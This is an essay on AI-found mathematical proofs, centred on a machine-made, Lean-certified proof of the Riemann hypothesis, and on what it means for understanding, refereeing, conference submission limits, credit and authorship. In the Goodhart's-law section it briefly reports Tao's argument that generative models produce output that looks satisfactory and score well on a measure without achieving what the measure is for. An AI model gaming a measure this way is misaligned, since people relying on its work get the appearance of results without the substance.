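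Many people want to understand the argument. Three days after the certification, the mathematicians Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed an open online collaboration, or Polymath project, with a human-readable proof as one of its goals. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Torres reports that Scott Aaronson expects the ideas to take years to distill. Perelman's much shorter proof of the Poincaré conjecture also took years to absorb, so it is no surprise that mathematicians don't fully understand this one after two weeks.

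### Why a correct proof may not be enough

William Thurston, a Fields medalist who worked in geometry and topology, made the best-known argument that mathematicians want more than correct proofs. In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had proposed that mathematicians clearly label speculative results to distinguish them from rigorous ones. Thurston replied in a 1994 essay, "On proof and progress in mathematics", that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. In a passage that Tao quotes, he rejected the idea of a production quota for theorems and proofs. He measured success by whether the work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math".

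Mathematicians often act as if Thurston were right. For example, they celebrated the later proofs of Szemerédi's theorem. DeMillo and Lipton give another example, the elementary proof of the prime number theorem that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg found half a century after the first proof.

Mathematicians also expect the author of a proof to explain it. Huiberts (2026) writes in *This is normal bad work* that anyone who proves a theorem must at least say which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. Journals send badly explained papers back for revision, and the ideas in them do not enter the canon until the author fixes the exposition.

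Fifteen years before Thurston, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a different argument in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs", which criticized a movement to prove formally that computer programs work. They argued that people come to believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it, and that formal derivations have little to do with that confidence. They therefore concluded that formal verification could never do for programs what proofs do for mathematics.

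Thurston's argument is about what proofs are for, while the 1979 argument is about why people believe them, so the Riemann proof tests the two separately. Mathematicians became confident within a day that the theorem was true, although nobody had read the proof, which is hard to reconcile with the 1979 account. Fukui, who discusses both essays, thinks the three authors were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the social process would end up. People did have to agree on the formal statement, rebuild the code and compare their results. But they were examining the statement and the software, and they did not learn from this how the argument works, so Thurston's view is unaffected.

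### DeMillo and Lipton's three objections

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton apply the 1979 thesis to OpenAI's October manuscripts. They make three objections to formal proofs by machines, which they call specification, regress and utility. The Riemann proof, which they do not discuss, is a good test of all three.

DeMillo and Lipton's objection about specification is that somebody has to check the definitions. Their example is Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid with flat sides. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside has twice as many of each, which gives 4, and a picture frame gives 0. Euler had no precise way to exclude such solids, and mathematicians took another hundred years to work out the right definition. DeMillo and Lipton expect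 the definitions behind any truly interesting theorem to need refining forever, and they predict that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" on such theorems.

That prediction was wrong for the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had found a problem of the kind DeMillo and Lipton describe, but they fixed it before Alpöge's proof existed. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean's version assigns it one anyway, and an early formal statement of the hypothesis depended on that value. If the value had been 0, the statement would have been false only because of Lean's choice. Fukui recounts that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes s = 1. The objection is much stronger for theorems whose definitions are long and new, such as the Hodge conjecture.

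The regress objection is that a proof checker is also a program, so somebody has to check the checker. DeMillo and Lipton cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that reading a program's source code is not enough to trust the program, because the compiler that translates it may be corrupt. They list what a user of Lean has to trust, and wrongly include the language model that found the argument. They also attribute July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture to blind spots that the proof checker nanoda shared with Lean's kernel, although the two programs had unrelated bugs.

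Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the shortened Riemann proof, including the two whose own reliability has been formally proved. A reasonable person can then stop doubting that the proof is correct.

Part of the regress objection still stands, though, because understanding protects a theorem in a way that checkers do not. In *Accepted proofs*, Granville (2023) discusses proofs that turned out to be flawed but mathematicians could correct because the plan behind them was robust enough. If someone found that every kernel had accepted a false step in the Riemann proof, hardly anyone today could say whether the rest of the argument would hold.

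The objection about utility is that an unreadable proof may be of little use even if the definitions are right and the checkers are flawless. For DeMillo and Lipton, a proof is valuable because other people can use its techniques on different problems. A formal proof that nobody can read conveys only one bit of information, verified or not verified, so they conclude that it "fails to function as a proof at all".

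As a test, they also suggest that a company with an important result could send someone to present it at an American Mathematical Society meeting and answer questions from the audience, since the society accepts all reasonable abstracts for short talks. Alpöge, by his own account, was not ready to explain all of his proof in November, so it did not yet meet this standard.

### What certainty is good for without insight

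But knowing only that a statement is true can be very useful. Number theorists have proved many conditional theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then Q". A proof of the hypothesis would establish Q, which is usually what people want to know about. DeMillo and Lipton dismiss this use, because a conditional theorem remains valid whether or not anyone proves the hypothesis, and nobody goes through the literature removing the "if". They are right about the conditional theorem, but it doesn't establish Q on its own.

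One such Q is an inequality about divisors. Guy Robin proved in the 1980s that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for every whole number n greater than 5,040, the sum of the divisors of n is less than

> e^γ · n · ln(ln n),

where e^γ is a constant, about 1.781. For n = 10,080, for example, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. By the end of November, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had combined Alpöge's theorem with a formal version of Robin's, so the inequality is now known to hold for every n above 5,040. He did not need to know how the Riemann proof works.

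Another example is a fast test for whether a number is prime, which Gary Miller described in 1976. The test repeats a short calculation with different starting values. If the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true, values up to 2(ln n)² are enough to detect any n that is not prime. For a 100-digit number, that means about 106,000 calculations. Alpöge's proof covers the form of the hypothesis that the test needs, so the guarantee no longer depends on a conjecture. The practical gain is small because mathematicians already had other reliable tests, but anyone can use the guarantee without understanding the proof.

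Certainty also saves mathematicians from futile work. If they knew the Riemann hypothesis was true, nobody would need to spend another year looking for a zero off the critical line. A disproof can save even more work. Mathematicians generally believed Erdős's unit distance conjecture before an OpenAI model found a counterexample, and even a bare certificate that it was false would have stopped them from trying to prove it.

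Fukui's paper on magic squares shows both uses on a small scale. He had claimed that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. When he formalized his 60-page argument, he had to state separately an assumption that it had passed over. Lean then confirmed that the theorem follows from this assumption. Fukui therefore has a conditional theorem instead of a full proof, and anyone who wants to continue can start from the assumption without working through the whole argument again.

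A certificate can make a proof easier to understand. On the day Alpöge released his code, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it. Anyone planning to spend months studying one of the two proofs knows that Alpöge's, at least, is correct. Sernau's group could also rewrite Alpöge's proof drastically because Lean would have rejected any version that no longer worked.

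DeMillo and Lipton's conclusion is too strong, because an unread formal proof still establishes that the theorem is true. But they are right that it does not spread the method. Fukui calls this gap an "understanding debt". Nobody can apply the idea to another problem unless someone understands why a chain of √x theta lifts gives the bound.

### How a proof can be too easy to read

To clear that debt, someone has to write a good exposition, and a smooth text is not always a good one. Tao argues that a proof can be "too slickly written", with routine and difficult steps made to look equally easy. A human author usually leaves traces of difficulty, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma, a change of notation or a paragraph clearly rewritten several times. These traces, which Tao calls "natural friction", show readers where to slow down and convey knowledge that the author never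 states outright. An AI system that polishes the text may remove this friction along with the typos, making the proof easier to read but harder to learn from.

Tao's evidence is mostly his own experience. He reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he later sought out Bourgain's work. But Tao was an exceptional reader, and others may have given up. An author could also mark the difficult steps and spare readers the struggle.

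For now, bad writing is the more common problem. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) finds "tremendous ideas" in OpenAI's October papers but calls the papers "atrociously written". In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite the papers and complete their citations.

After a proof has been explained well, mathematicians still have to canonicalize it, which is the slowest stage in Tao's pipeline. For the Riemann proof, they would have to decide how general the theorem should be, find the right argument for it and connect it to related work. That work includes Stepanov's method, an older way to prove an analogous statement in a different setting, which inspired Alpöge's approach.

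Sernau's rewrite cut the proof to less than a hundredth of its length in five days, but that doesn't show that AI can speed up canonicalization too. His group published two editions, and the one they call readable has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one, so the shortest proof is evidently not the easiest to follow. Lean can check that a shorter proof is still correct, but not which version mathematicians will want to teach.

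### How AI proofs of Euclid differ from human ones

A study of Euclid's *Elements* shows more precisely how AI proofs differ from human ones. The *Elements* contains 465 propositions, which build on one another and on a small set of definitions, postulates and common notions. For *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues had three models prove every proposition. Claude Opus 4.6 proved the full set three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra once each. For each proposition, a fresh instance of the model received the statement and a list of the earlier results it could cite, but no human proof. The researchers compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English edition.

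They measured the overlap between two proofs by dividing the number of results that both cite by the number that at least one cites. If one proof cites A, B and C, and the other cites B, C, D and E, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4. The average overlap was about 0.68 between two Opus runs, but about 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath.

| | Heath | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to definitions, postulates and common notions | 13% | about 40% |
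| Average distance back to a cited result | 86 places | 111 places |
| Average length of a proof | 314 words | 568 words |

The models tended to work from basic definitions where Heath's text cites a later proposition that already establishes what is needed. The researchers call this "building from the ground up". For Proposition 5.18, which is about ratios, the human proof uses contradiction and three earlier propositions. The AI proof checks the claim directly from the definition of proportion, and the two proofs share no citations.

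About 68 percent of the Opus proofs still followed the human route and differed only in how much detail they cited. About 27 percent took a different route, and this share rose with the difficulty of the proposition, from 10 percent where the human proof was shortest to 69 percent where it was longest. Even when the AI took a different route, nearly half of the extra results it cited were ones the human proof relied on indirectly.

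This pattern could help explain why mathematicians find AI proofs hard to follow. Readers who know a field recognize its standard results, so they can quickly follow a proof that cites them. A proof that starts from the definitions makes them work through steps that those results would let them skip. But the researchers did not ask anyone to read the proofs, so they have not shown that the AI versions are harder to understand.

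Some of the difference may also come from the setup of the comparison. Heath often leaves postulates and common notions unstated where the models cite them, which inflates the gap between 13 and 40 percent. The comparison also used only one human text, so it can't show how much two human authors would differ. Telling GPT-6 Astra to prefer established propositions had almost no effect. Giving it a table of theorem statements from earlier books brought its citations slightly closer to Heath's, so the models may have avoided some theorems because they could not see the statements. Even then, 42 to 48 percent of GPT-6 Astra's citations were to the foundations.

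The habit may not carry over to research either. In First Proof, the models often made the opposite mistake of citing powerful theorems that did not exist or did not apply.

### Whether machines can do the explaining

AI systems already explain familiar mathematics well. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive guide that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote at Dunn's request. It begins with a sum that a reader could do by hand and then shows why the zeta function is connected to the primes. Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so a sum over all whole numbers can equal a product over the primes. Euler discovered this in the eighteenth century, and the model could draw on the explanations that teachers have refined ever since.

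It has no such tradition to draw on for the new part of the Riemann proof, and the results so far are mixed. With AI help, Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide in two days, which he could not have done alone, but the guide does not prove the main inequality. AI agents have also gone through the shortened Lean proof piece by piece and written an account of it, but no human had refereed that account when Fukui described it. Alpöge had access to Claude and an obvious reason to publish a readable paper, but according to Landymore, he wrote after the release that he had assumed he could not "produce anything readable anyway".

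These are early attempts, and a model can rewrite an entire paper in hours if readers complain, while a human author usually changes only a few passages. AI will therefore probably do much of the routine writing, but fast rewriting doesn't show that a model can find the idea that makes a new argument seem natural. People who could look for such ideas may have little reason to, because the profession mainly rewards new theorems. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, wants the profession to give similar credit for what he calls "motivated explanations".

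Fukui sensibly suggests judging any explanation, whoever writes it, by whether people can use the ideas afterwards. Researchers could apply this standard by giving two groups of number theorists different accounts of the same proof and asking them to adapt the method to a new problem. In the existing studies, Li and colleagues instead counted citations, and the First Proof referees graded the writing.

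## Refereeing, journals and conferences

Mathematicians don't have time to study every new proof that someone posts, so they rely on journals and conferences to pick out the ones that deserve attention. Editors rely on referees, who judge much more than whether a proof is correct.

Compulsory refereeing is fairly recent. In his history of peer review, Fukui recounts that the first learned journals, founded in 1665, had editors but no referees. The Royal Society began commissioning written reports in the 1830s, and its first two referees disagreed. *Nature* did not require reports on every paper until 1973.

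### What referees do

Fukui distinguishes five functions of refereeing. A proof assistant can perform one of them fully and another in part:

| Function | Question | What a proof assistant can do |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the argument have gaps? | All of it, once the proof is formal |
| Fidelity | Does the paper prove what it claims to prove? | Part of it |
| Significance | Is the result new and important? | None of it |
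| Understanding | Can other mathematicians read, check and use the result? | None of it |
| Credit | Who gets jobs, grants and prizes? | None of it |

Referees influence credit only indirectly, because employers and funders look at what a person has published.

To check fidelity, people still have to judge what the formal statement means. Fukui says the effective referees of Levent Alpöge's theorem were the experts who wrote and checked Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, although they did that work years before his proof existed. Fukui concedes that most papers have no formal statement that experts vetted in advance.

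Judging a result's significance may become harder. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026), a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that mathematicians used to judge significance largely by difficulty, so a result mattered if it overcame a famous obstacle. Once machines can overcome such obstacles on demand, editors and referees have to decide directly which questions are worth discussing.

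Formal proofs would still save referees a lot of work. Suppose a referee spends 20 hours on a paper, 15 of them checking correctness. If every paper came with a formal proof of the right statement, each would take 5 hours to referee, and the same referees could handle four times as many submissions.

Fukui compares two proofs to show how far refereeing and acceptance can diverge. Shinichi Mochizuki's purported proof of the abc conjecture passed peer review and appeared in 2021 in his own institute's journal. He is the journal's chief editor, but a committee that excluded him made the decision. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix had reported a serious gap three years earlier, and mathematicians have generally not accepted the proof. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis had no journal referees, and the Lean community certified it in a day. Both cases are extreme, and the two proofs were never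 tested in the same way because nobody has formalized Mochizuki's argument.

### Why volunteers cannot keep up

Referees work without pay and, as Tao notes, largely without credit, while authors get the benefit of publication. If every submission goes to two referees, a mathematician who submits two papers a year on her own needs four reports and can write four in return. If AI helps her submit eight papers, she needs 16 reports, but no journal can make her write 16. Submitters who don't understand their own papers also need referees, but they can't referee for anyone else.

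Rejections make the problem worse, because authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal. Suppose mathematicians write 100 papers a year, journals accept half of what they receive, and authors give up after three rejections. The journals then receive 175 submissions and publish about 88 papers. If mathematicians write 200 papers and the journals still publish only 88, the acceptance rate has to fall to about 17 percent, and submissions rise to about 500. Doubling the number of papers therefore almost triples the demand for referees. Editors can reduce that demand by rejecting some papers without sending them to referees, though they need time to do so.

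Individual authors have little reason to publish more slowly. Harlev (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma in *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*. The profession rewards whoever solves a problem first and does little to reward good writing. If some people use AI to publish as fast as possible, others have to do the same or lose the credit for being first, even if everyone would prefer a slower pace. Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, solved an open problem in queueing theory with AI and then spent three weeks improving the proof with his advisor. Partway through, he began to worry that someone else would publish a solution first.

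He therefore wants journals and conferences to change what they reward without waiting for the whole profession to agree. Small ones can move first, and others can copy what works.

### How fast submissions are growing

The best figures come from computer science conferences, where acceptance by a leading conference counts for about as much as publication in a good journal. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is one of the two most prestigious conferences in theoretical computer science. SODA and ITCS cover the same field, and ICLR is a large machine learning conference. The table compares them with the preprint server arXiv.

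| Venue | Earlier submissions | Recent submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOC | about 800 for 2026 | 1,665 for 2027 | about 108% |
| SODA | 2026 edition | 2027 edition | 50% |
| ITCS | 2026 edition | 2027 edition | 66% |
| ICLR | 20,000 for 2026 | 60,000 for 2027 | 200% |
| arXiv, all subjects | 20,569 in September 2024 | 40,363 in September 2026 | 96% |
| arXiv, mathematics | 35,307 in January–August 2025 | 47,127 in January–August 2026 | 33% |

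STOC's organizers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without new limits. Even with the limits, the public list of submissions has 1,665 papers. The program committee has 99 members, so if each paper needs three reviews, that is about 50 reviews per member, compared with 24 a year earlier. Members can pass some of this work to outside reviewers, who are also volunteers.

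Harlev reports that monthly arXiv submissions have almost doubled since 2025 in the most affected fields of mathematics, which include combinatorics. He uses these figures as a proxy for submissions to journals. They could overstate journal submissions, because some preprints never go to a journal, or understate them, because a paper that three journals reject appears on arXiv only once.

The share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 percent in April 2026 to 25 percent in August, according to Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. In 6 percent of the August preprints, the authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Part of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

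### Limits on submissions

arXiv does not referee papers, but volunteer moderators screen them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced a limit on submissions from October 1 and explained that September's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The limit is two submissions per person per month, with at most three active at a time, and rejected papers count toward it, as Avasthi (2026) describes. arXiv calls it a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

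Such a limit gives authors a reason to submit only their best work, since a weak paper uses up a place that a stronger one could have had. But this limit affects very few people. An author who posted ten papers in the first eight months of 2026 was among the most productive 0.5% in mathematics, and the limit would have allowed 16. It also applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

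arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, the first month under the limit, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4 percent more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3 percent over the previous two years. One month is weak evidence, and STOC may have contributed to the rise by requiring authors to submit their papers to arXiv by its November 2 deadline.

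Avasthi objects that arXiv now lets its moderators' available time determine how much science enters the record. This is a serious objection to limits on a server meant to make work available, but a weaker one to limits at a conference, which has to select papers anyway.

STOC's own limit is stricter in that nobody may be an author on more than five submissions, so taking turns does not get around it. The committee wanted to keep the number of papers low enough for real discussion. But the limit does not prevent growth from many new people submitting one paper each. Harlev notes that ICLR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* have also introduced quotas.

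### STOC's other rules

The committee's other new rules for 2027 address the quality of papers and whether their authors understand them. It describes them all as experiments.

STOC submissions are no longer anonymous, and the organizers post all of them publicly, so authors who submit nonsense do so under their own names. The committee also wants to discourage people from sending unfinished drafts to meet the deadline. Public posting lets reviewers give a paper to a language model without breaking confidentiality. Under the call for papers, the committee may reject a paper without full review if its exposition is too poor.

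Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but authors must disclose any substantive use and reviewers remain responsible for their judgments. arXiv also permits authors to use AI as a tool, and many journals and publishers have guidelines on disclosure, according to the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics, which Tao recommends. Disclosure rules depend on honesty, but authors who expect reviewers to mark them down for using AI have a reason to hide it. Tao thinks mathematicians should avoid that outcome at all costs.

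The most unusual rule requires every submission to include a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the work. Under STOC's instructions, the author must be visible and give the talk in person, though AI may help with the slides. The organizers treat a paper without a video as withdrawn. Only the committee and reviewers can see the videos. They don't have to watch them, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

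The video is meant to take much more work for authors who don't understand their paper than for those who do. An author who knows the argument can record a simple talk in an afternoon, while one who only prompted a model has to learn the subject first. However, an author could read out a script that a model wrote, and reviewers cannot ask questions during a recording. The rule also takes up reviewers' time. If three reviewers watched a 25-minute video for each of the 1,665 papers, each committee member would spend about 21 hours watching.

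### The FOCS survey

The organizers of FOCS, the other leading conference in theoretical computer science, have not yet decided whether to follow. After a discussion at the November 2026 meeting, *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, 2026) asked researchers for their views on the 2027 edition. The survey is open until January 4, 2027, and is not binding.

Many of the questions are about measures that STOC has adopted, including submission limits, videos and public posting. One is whether "incomprehensible exposition is sufficient grounds for rejection", even for a strong result. Another is whether reviewers should avoid penalizing a paper just because its authors used AI.

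Some of these measures conflict with double-blind review, which hides authors' and reviewers' identities from each other to stop reviewers from favoring famous names. A video of the author reveals who wrote the paper, and public posting usually does too. Rabani and colleagues therefore ask whether anonymity should take priority over the new measures. STOC has given up anonymity, so a reviewer short of time may be tempted to trust well-known authors and skip papers by others.

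The survey also raises larger questions, such as whether FOCS should give less weight to solving major problems and more to new questions and definitions. Omer Reingold, a computer scientist at Stanford, would probably consider these more useful. In *Speeding Up the Process of Mourning* (2026), he accepts that the publication system has urgent problems, but calls the hope that slightly different rules will preserve the old way of working "bargaining". He is right that a submission limit doesn't help anyone decide what to value, but a committee with twice as many papers and the same number of reviewers needs some rule in the meantime.

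### New places to publish and check proofs

Other mathematicians are building alternatives to the traditional journal, each of which takes on only some of the five functions.

The Palomar registry records and checks results verified in Lean. Authors can use it to get a public record that the proof of a formal theorem has been checked, without asking a referee to read it. They still need someone to judge whether the theorem is interesting and to explain it.

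ProofForum is for AI-generated proofs that people have not yet examined. Its founder, Marco Trombetti of the University of Naples, wants mathematicians to point out gaps, repair arguments, identify known results and eventually certify proofs as correct. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026) proposes to record who generated, verified and explained each result, so that checking becomes a visible contribution. Ordinary referees are anonymous, so they can't build a reputation this way. A public record of failed attempts could also save others from paying to repeat the same computation.

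Trombetti has posted AI-generated papers that claim to solve problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory. He has not checked every detail and hopes that someone who cares about the problems will. Relying on volunteers is a weak point of the project, because the Erdős problems website also has an open forum and an interested community, yet it accumulated dozens of unassessed submissions. Recording checks gives people more reason to do them only if employers or colleagues value the record.

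Mathematical Discourse, which Tao lists among promising new projects, is a peer-reviewed video journal for research talks. It gives mathematicians a professional reason to prepare explanations, because the explanations count as publications. But a good video takes a lot of work. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The STOC Video* that she spent about half a week on a 21-minute talk about her paper for STOC 2026. The video had 2,900 views but only 41 hours of total watch time, equivalent to 114 complete viewings, which is still a large audience for a technical talk.

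Tao suggests that traditional journals could use AI tools to flag submissions with inadequate verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, much as they already use software to detect plagiarism. Editors could then send only the remaining papers to referees. He does not think such tools can replace referees, because other mathematicians still have to accept a result.

### Should authors have to give a talk?

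Tao also proposes, as a rule of thumb, that authors should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct mathematics and proper credit to earlier work. The rule makes authors understand their result before they ask for a referee's time. STOC's video requirement is a weaker version that a conference can apply to more than a thousand papers.

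Tao's rule tests whether authors understand their argument, but journals would still need a separate check for correctness, because an author can give a good talk on a flawed proof. Andrew Wiles had already lectured on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when a referee exposed a gap in it.

As a test, DeMillo and Lipton suggest that companies present one important result at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), where the audience can ask questions live. The society screens out unintelligible abstracts and elementary "proofs" of famous theorems, but accepting a talk does not certify that the result is correct. The proposal relies on reputation, because a company that repeatedly presented broken arguments to experts would lose credibility, whereas one that posts hundreds of files risks much less.

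DeMillo and Lipton also object to companies choosing the referees who screen their manuscripts. But OpenAI's unit distance proof benefited from review by nine mathematicians the company had chosen. They published their assessment under their own names, so their reputations were at stake too. They could explain the argument to other experts, and the result would probably have done well at an AMS meeting.

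Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because he could not yet explain all of it when he released it. If the rule had kept him from posting the code, mathematicians would have lost a great deal. Michael Rubinstein's guide, Anthropic's much shorter formal proof, and Andrew Sutherland's result about divisors all started from the files he posted.

The rule makes much more sense if it applies only to journals. Anyone could then use the certified theorem while the journal waited for a paper that explains it. The delay would affect the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Fukui, the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a two-year wait and general acceptance, so the two years could not begin until such an outlet published the proof. He argues that the institute wrote these rules for a time when nobody could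 check correctness directly.

Tao's rule also assumes that a proof's authors will explain it. The first person able to explain a machine-made proof may have had no part in finding it, as with the unit distance result. A journal could therefore accept a talk from anyone who understands the proof and takes responsibility for the written account.

At an AMS meeting, Alpöge could have presented the theorem, its overall plan and the results of the formal checks, and said which parts he could not explain. DeMillo and Lipton write that if an argument fails such an encounter, "mathematics will have lost nothing". But if Alpöge had failed to answer the audience's questions, the theorem would still have been true, and ignoring it would have been a mistake. The threat to a speaker's reputation works best against false claims. It gives a company little reason to explain a certified proof, because nobody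 in the audience can show that the theorem is wrong.

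## Credit, priority, authorship and hiring

More mathematicians would explain certified proofs if explanations could get them jobs. But jobs and prizes have gone mainly to people who were first to prove a hard theorem. That made sense while proofs were scarce, because proving such a theorem was good evidence of insight and even outsiders could recognize the achievement.

### Why the first proof earned the credit

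*AI is breaking our proxies for expertise* (Goedecke, 2026) divides mathematics into solving puzzles and generating ideas. Goedecke, a software engineer, thinks the ideas are the real intellectual work but are very hard to judge. To show this, he invents the "Goedecke set", the set of natural numbers whose digits add up to a prime. Anyone can make up such a concept in a minute, and experts may need decades to find out whether a new concept is worth having. A famous open problem makes judging easier, because if many good mathematicians have failed to solve it and one succeeds, that person probably had a good idea. Only the first proof is evidence of a good idea in this way, since anyone who proves the theorem later may have taken the idea from it.

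When AI makes theorems easier to prove, having proved one becomes weaker evidence of exceptional insight, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them have exceptional insight. Half of those 100 have proved a hard theorem, but only 2 percent of the other 900 have. A committee that picks at random from the 68 applicants with a theorem has a 74 percent chance of getting someone exceptional. Now suppose AI raises the two rates to 90 percent and 60 percent. Then 630 applicants have a theorem, only 90 of them are exceptional, and the committee's chance falls to 14 percent, compared with 10 percent if it picked at random from all 1,000 applicants.

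Rewarding the first proof caused problems even before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a conference talk, after he had left academia and founded a machine-learning company. He never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would, but by claiming the result he had removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

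Bessis's second-best theorem belongs to Garside theory, a specialized part of algebra. The proof took only a few pages once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the language to state it. He never submitted the paper to a journal, but he used a definition from it to prove a well-known conjecture about complex reflection groups, and that proof permanently raised his standing. Bessis describes the self who solved the conjecture as a "social parasite" of the self who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

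Bessis describes, with some exaggeration, an unwritten honor code in the profession under which definitions earn no credit, exposition counts against its author, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. He quotes G. H. Hardy, who wrote that "Exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." Bessis's own career is only one case, but it shows that the work a mathematician gets credit for can be very different from what they consider their real achievement.

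### Goodhart's law

Tao applies Goodhart's law to mathematics, quoting the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure here is the number of solved problems, which stops tracking the field's other goals when people pursue it alone.

Tao gives two reasons why AI is especially likely to cause this. Generative models optimize for output that looks satisfactory, so they are good at scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is supposed to measure. AI companies also have a financial interest in achievements they can easily demonstrate and quote, such as solving a famous problem.

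His first reason applies less to correctness when a proof is in Lean, but Lean does not check whether an argument teaches anybody anything.

Tao therefore wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization. This would be a large change, since a good explanation, unlike a first proof, has no single obvious date on which to base credit.

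### Who is the author?

Before mathematicians can give credit, they need to know who did the work. By late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed an AI contribution, as Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) takes the firmest position. It grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, after which a working group spent eight months drafting it. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and its website lists 2,616 signatories. Among its recommendations are three rules for authors:

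- Credit and responsibility belong to humans, and authors should not give them to automated systems.
- The human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the results and for complete and accurate citations.
- Authors should actively look for the earlier work that made a result possible, and say so in the paper if they cannot attribute it properly.

The largest AI companies handle authorship differently. The same Quanta article reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

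An author traditionally gets credit for a result and takes responsibility for its mistakes, and each convention handles these roles differently. A company can take responsibility for mistakes, as OpenAI did when it withdrew three of its October manuscripts, but a hiring committee can't tell from the company's name on a paper which employees contributed what. Naming Claude gives more information about where the argument came from, but a model cannot take responsibility for a paper in the sense the working group intends. Under the Leiden rule, someone must always take responsibility for the paper, but a person who typed one prompt may be the only author of an argument they could not have found.

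The working group does not mean that such a person deserves all the credit. It writes that AI may obscure "the collective human labor behind a result", and the models learned their mathematics from that labor. The newsletter post *The Leiden Declaration* objects that the working group's worry about attribution risks putting individual credit above progress in the field, and proposes regarding all proven mathematics as a product of humanity. That may be a reasonable way to think about training data, but citations also help readers find sources. When ProofCouncil adapted Richard Schwartz's paper without naming it, readers also lost the easiest way to find the original argument.

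Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist at Cambridge, has not endorsed the Leiden Declaration either. According to the essay *mathematics is not rational really*, he objects in particular to the passage that reserves credit for humans. Since 1999 he has thought it very likely that mathematics will one day proceed without mathematicians, though he is not happy about it. If he is right, a rule that only people can receive credit will reflect less and less accurately who did the work.

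People also dispute credit when they agree that a machine found the proof. Kakaes, in the Quanta Magazine column *Transformation*, notes that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result depended on others' long research program, and that its announcement began an argument about who deserves the credit. Priority has become harder to settle too. Zhou had a manuscript on Connes's conjecture only days before OpenAI's announcement, and such a short lead is weak evidence of who had more insight, especially when both sides used AI.

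### Guo's proposal to subtract what AI could do

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes judging the human part of a paper by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if the author did it by hand. Authors would get credit for what is left, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating a concept or organizing a theory. They would also get credit for taking responsibility for the mathematics.

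Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy's months of research behind problem 6 in First Proof's June round make a good test, because ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved the problem with the same general strategy. Guo's rule would work like this:

1. The evaluator subtracts the proof, because a standard tool has produced a correct one.
2. The strategy goes too, since the model found it without help.
3. The question remains. The organizers gave it to the model ready-made, so the test does not show that the model would have thought of asking it.
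4. Any concepts or connections in the wider research also remain, unless a tool could have produced them as well.

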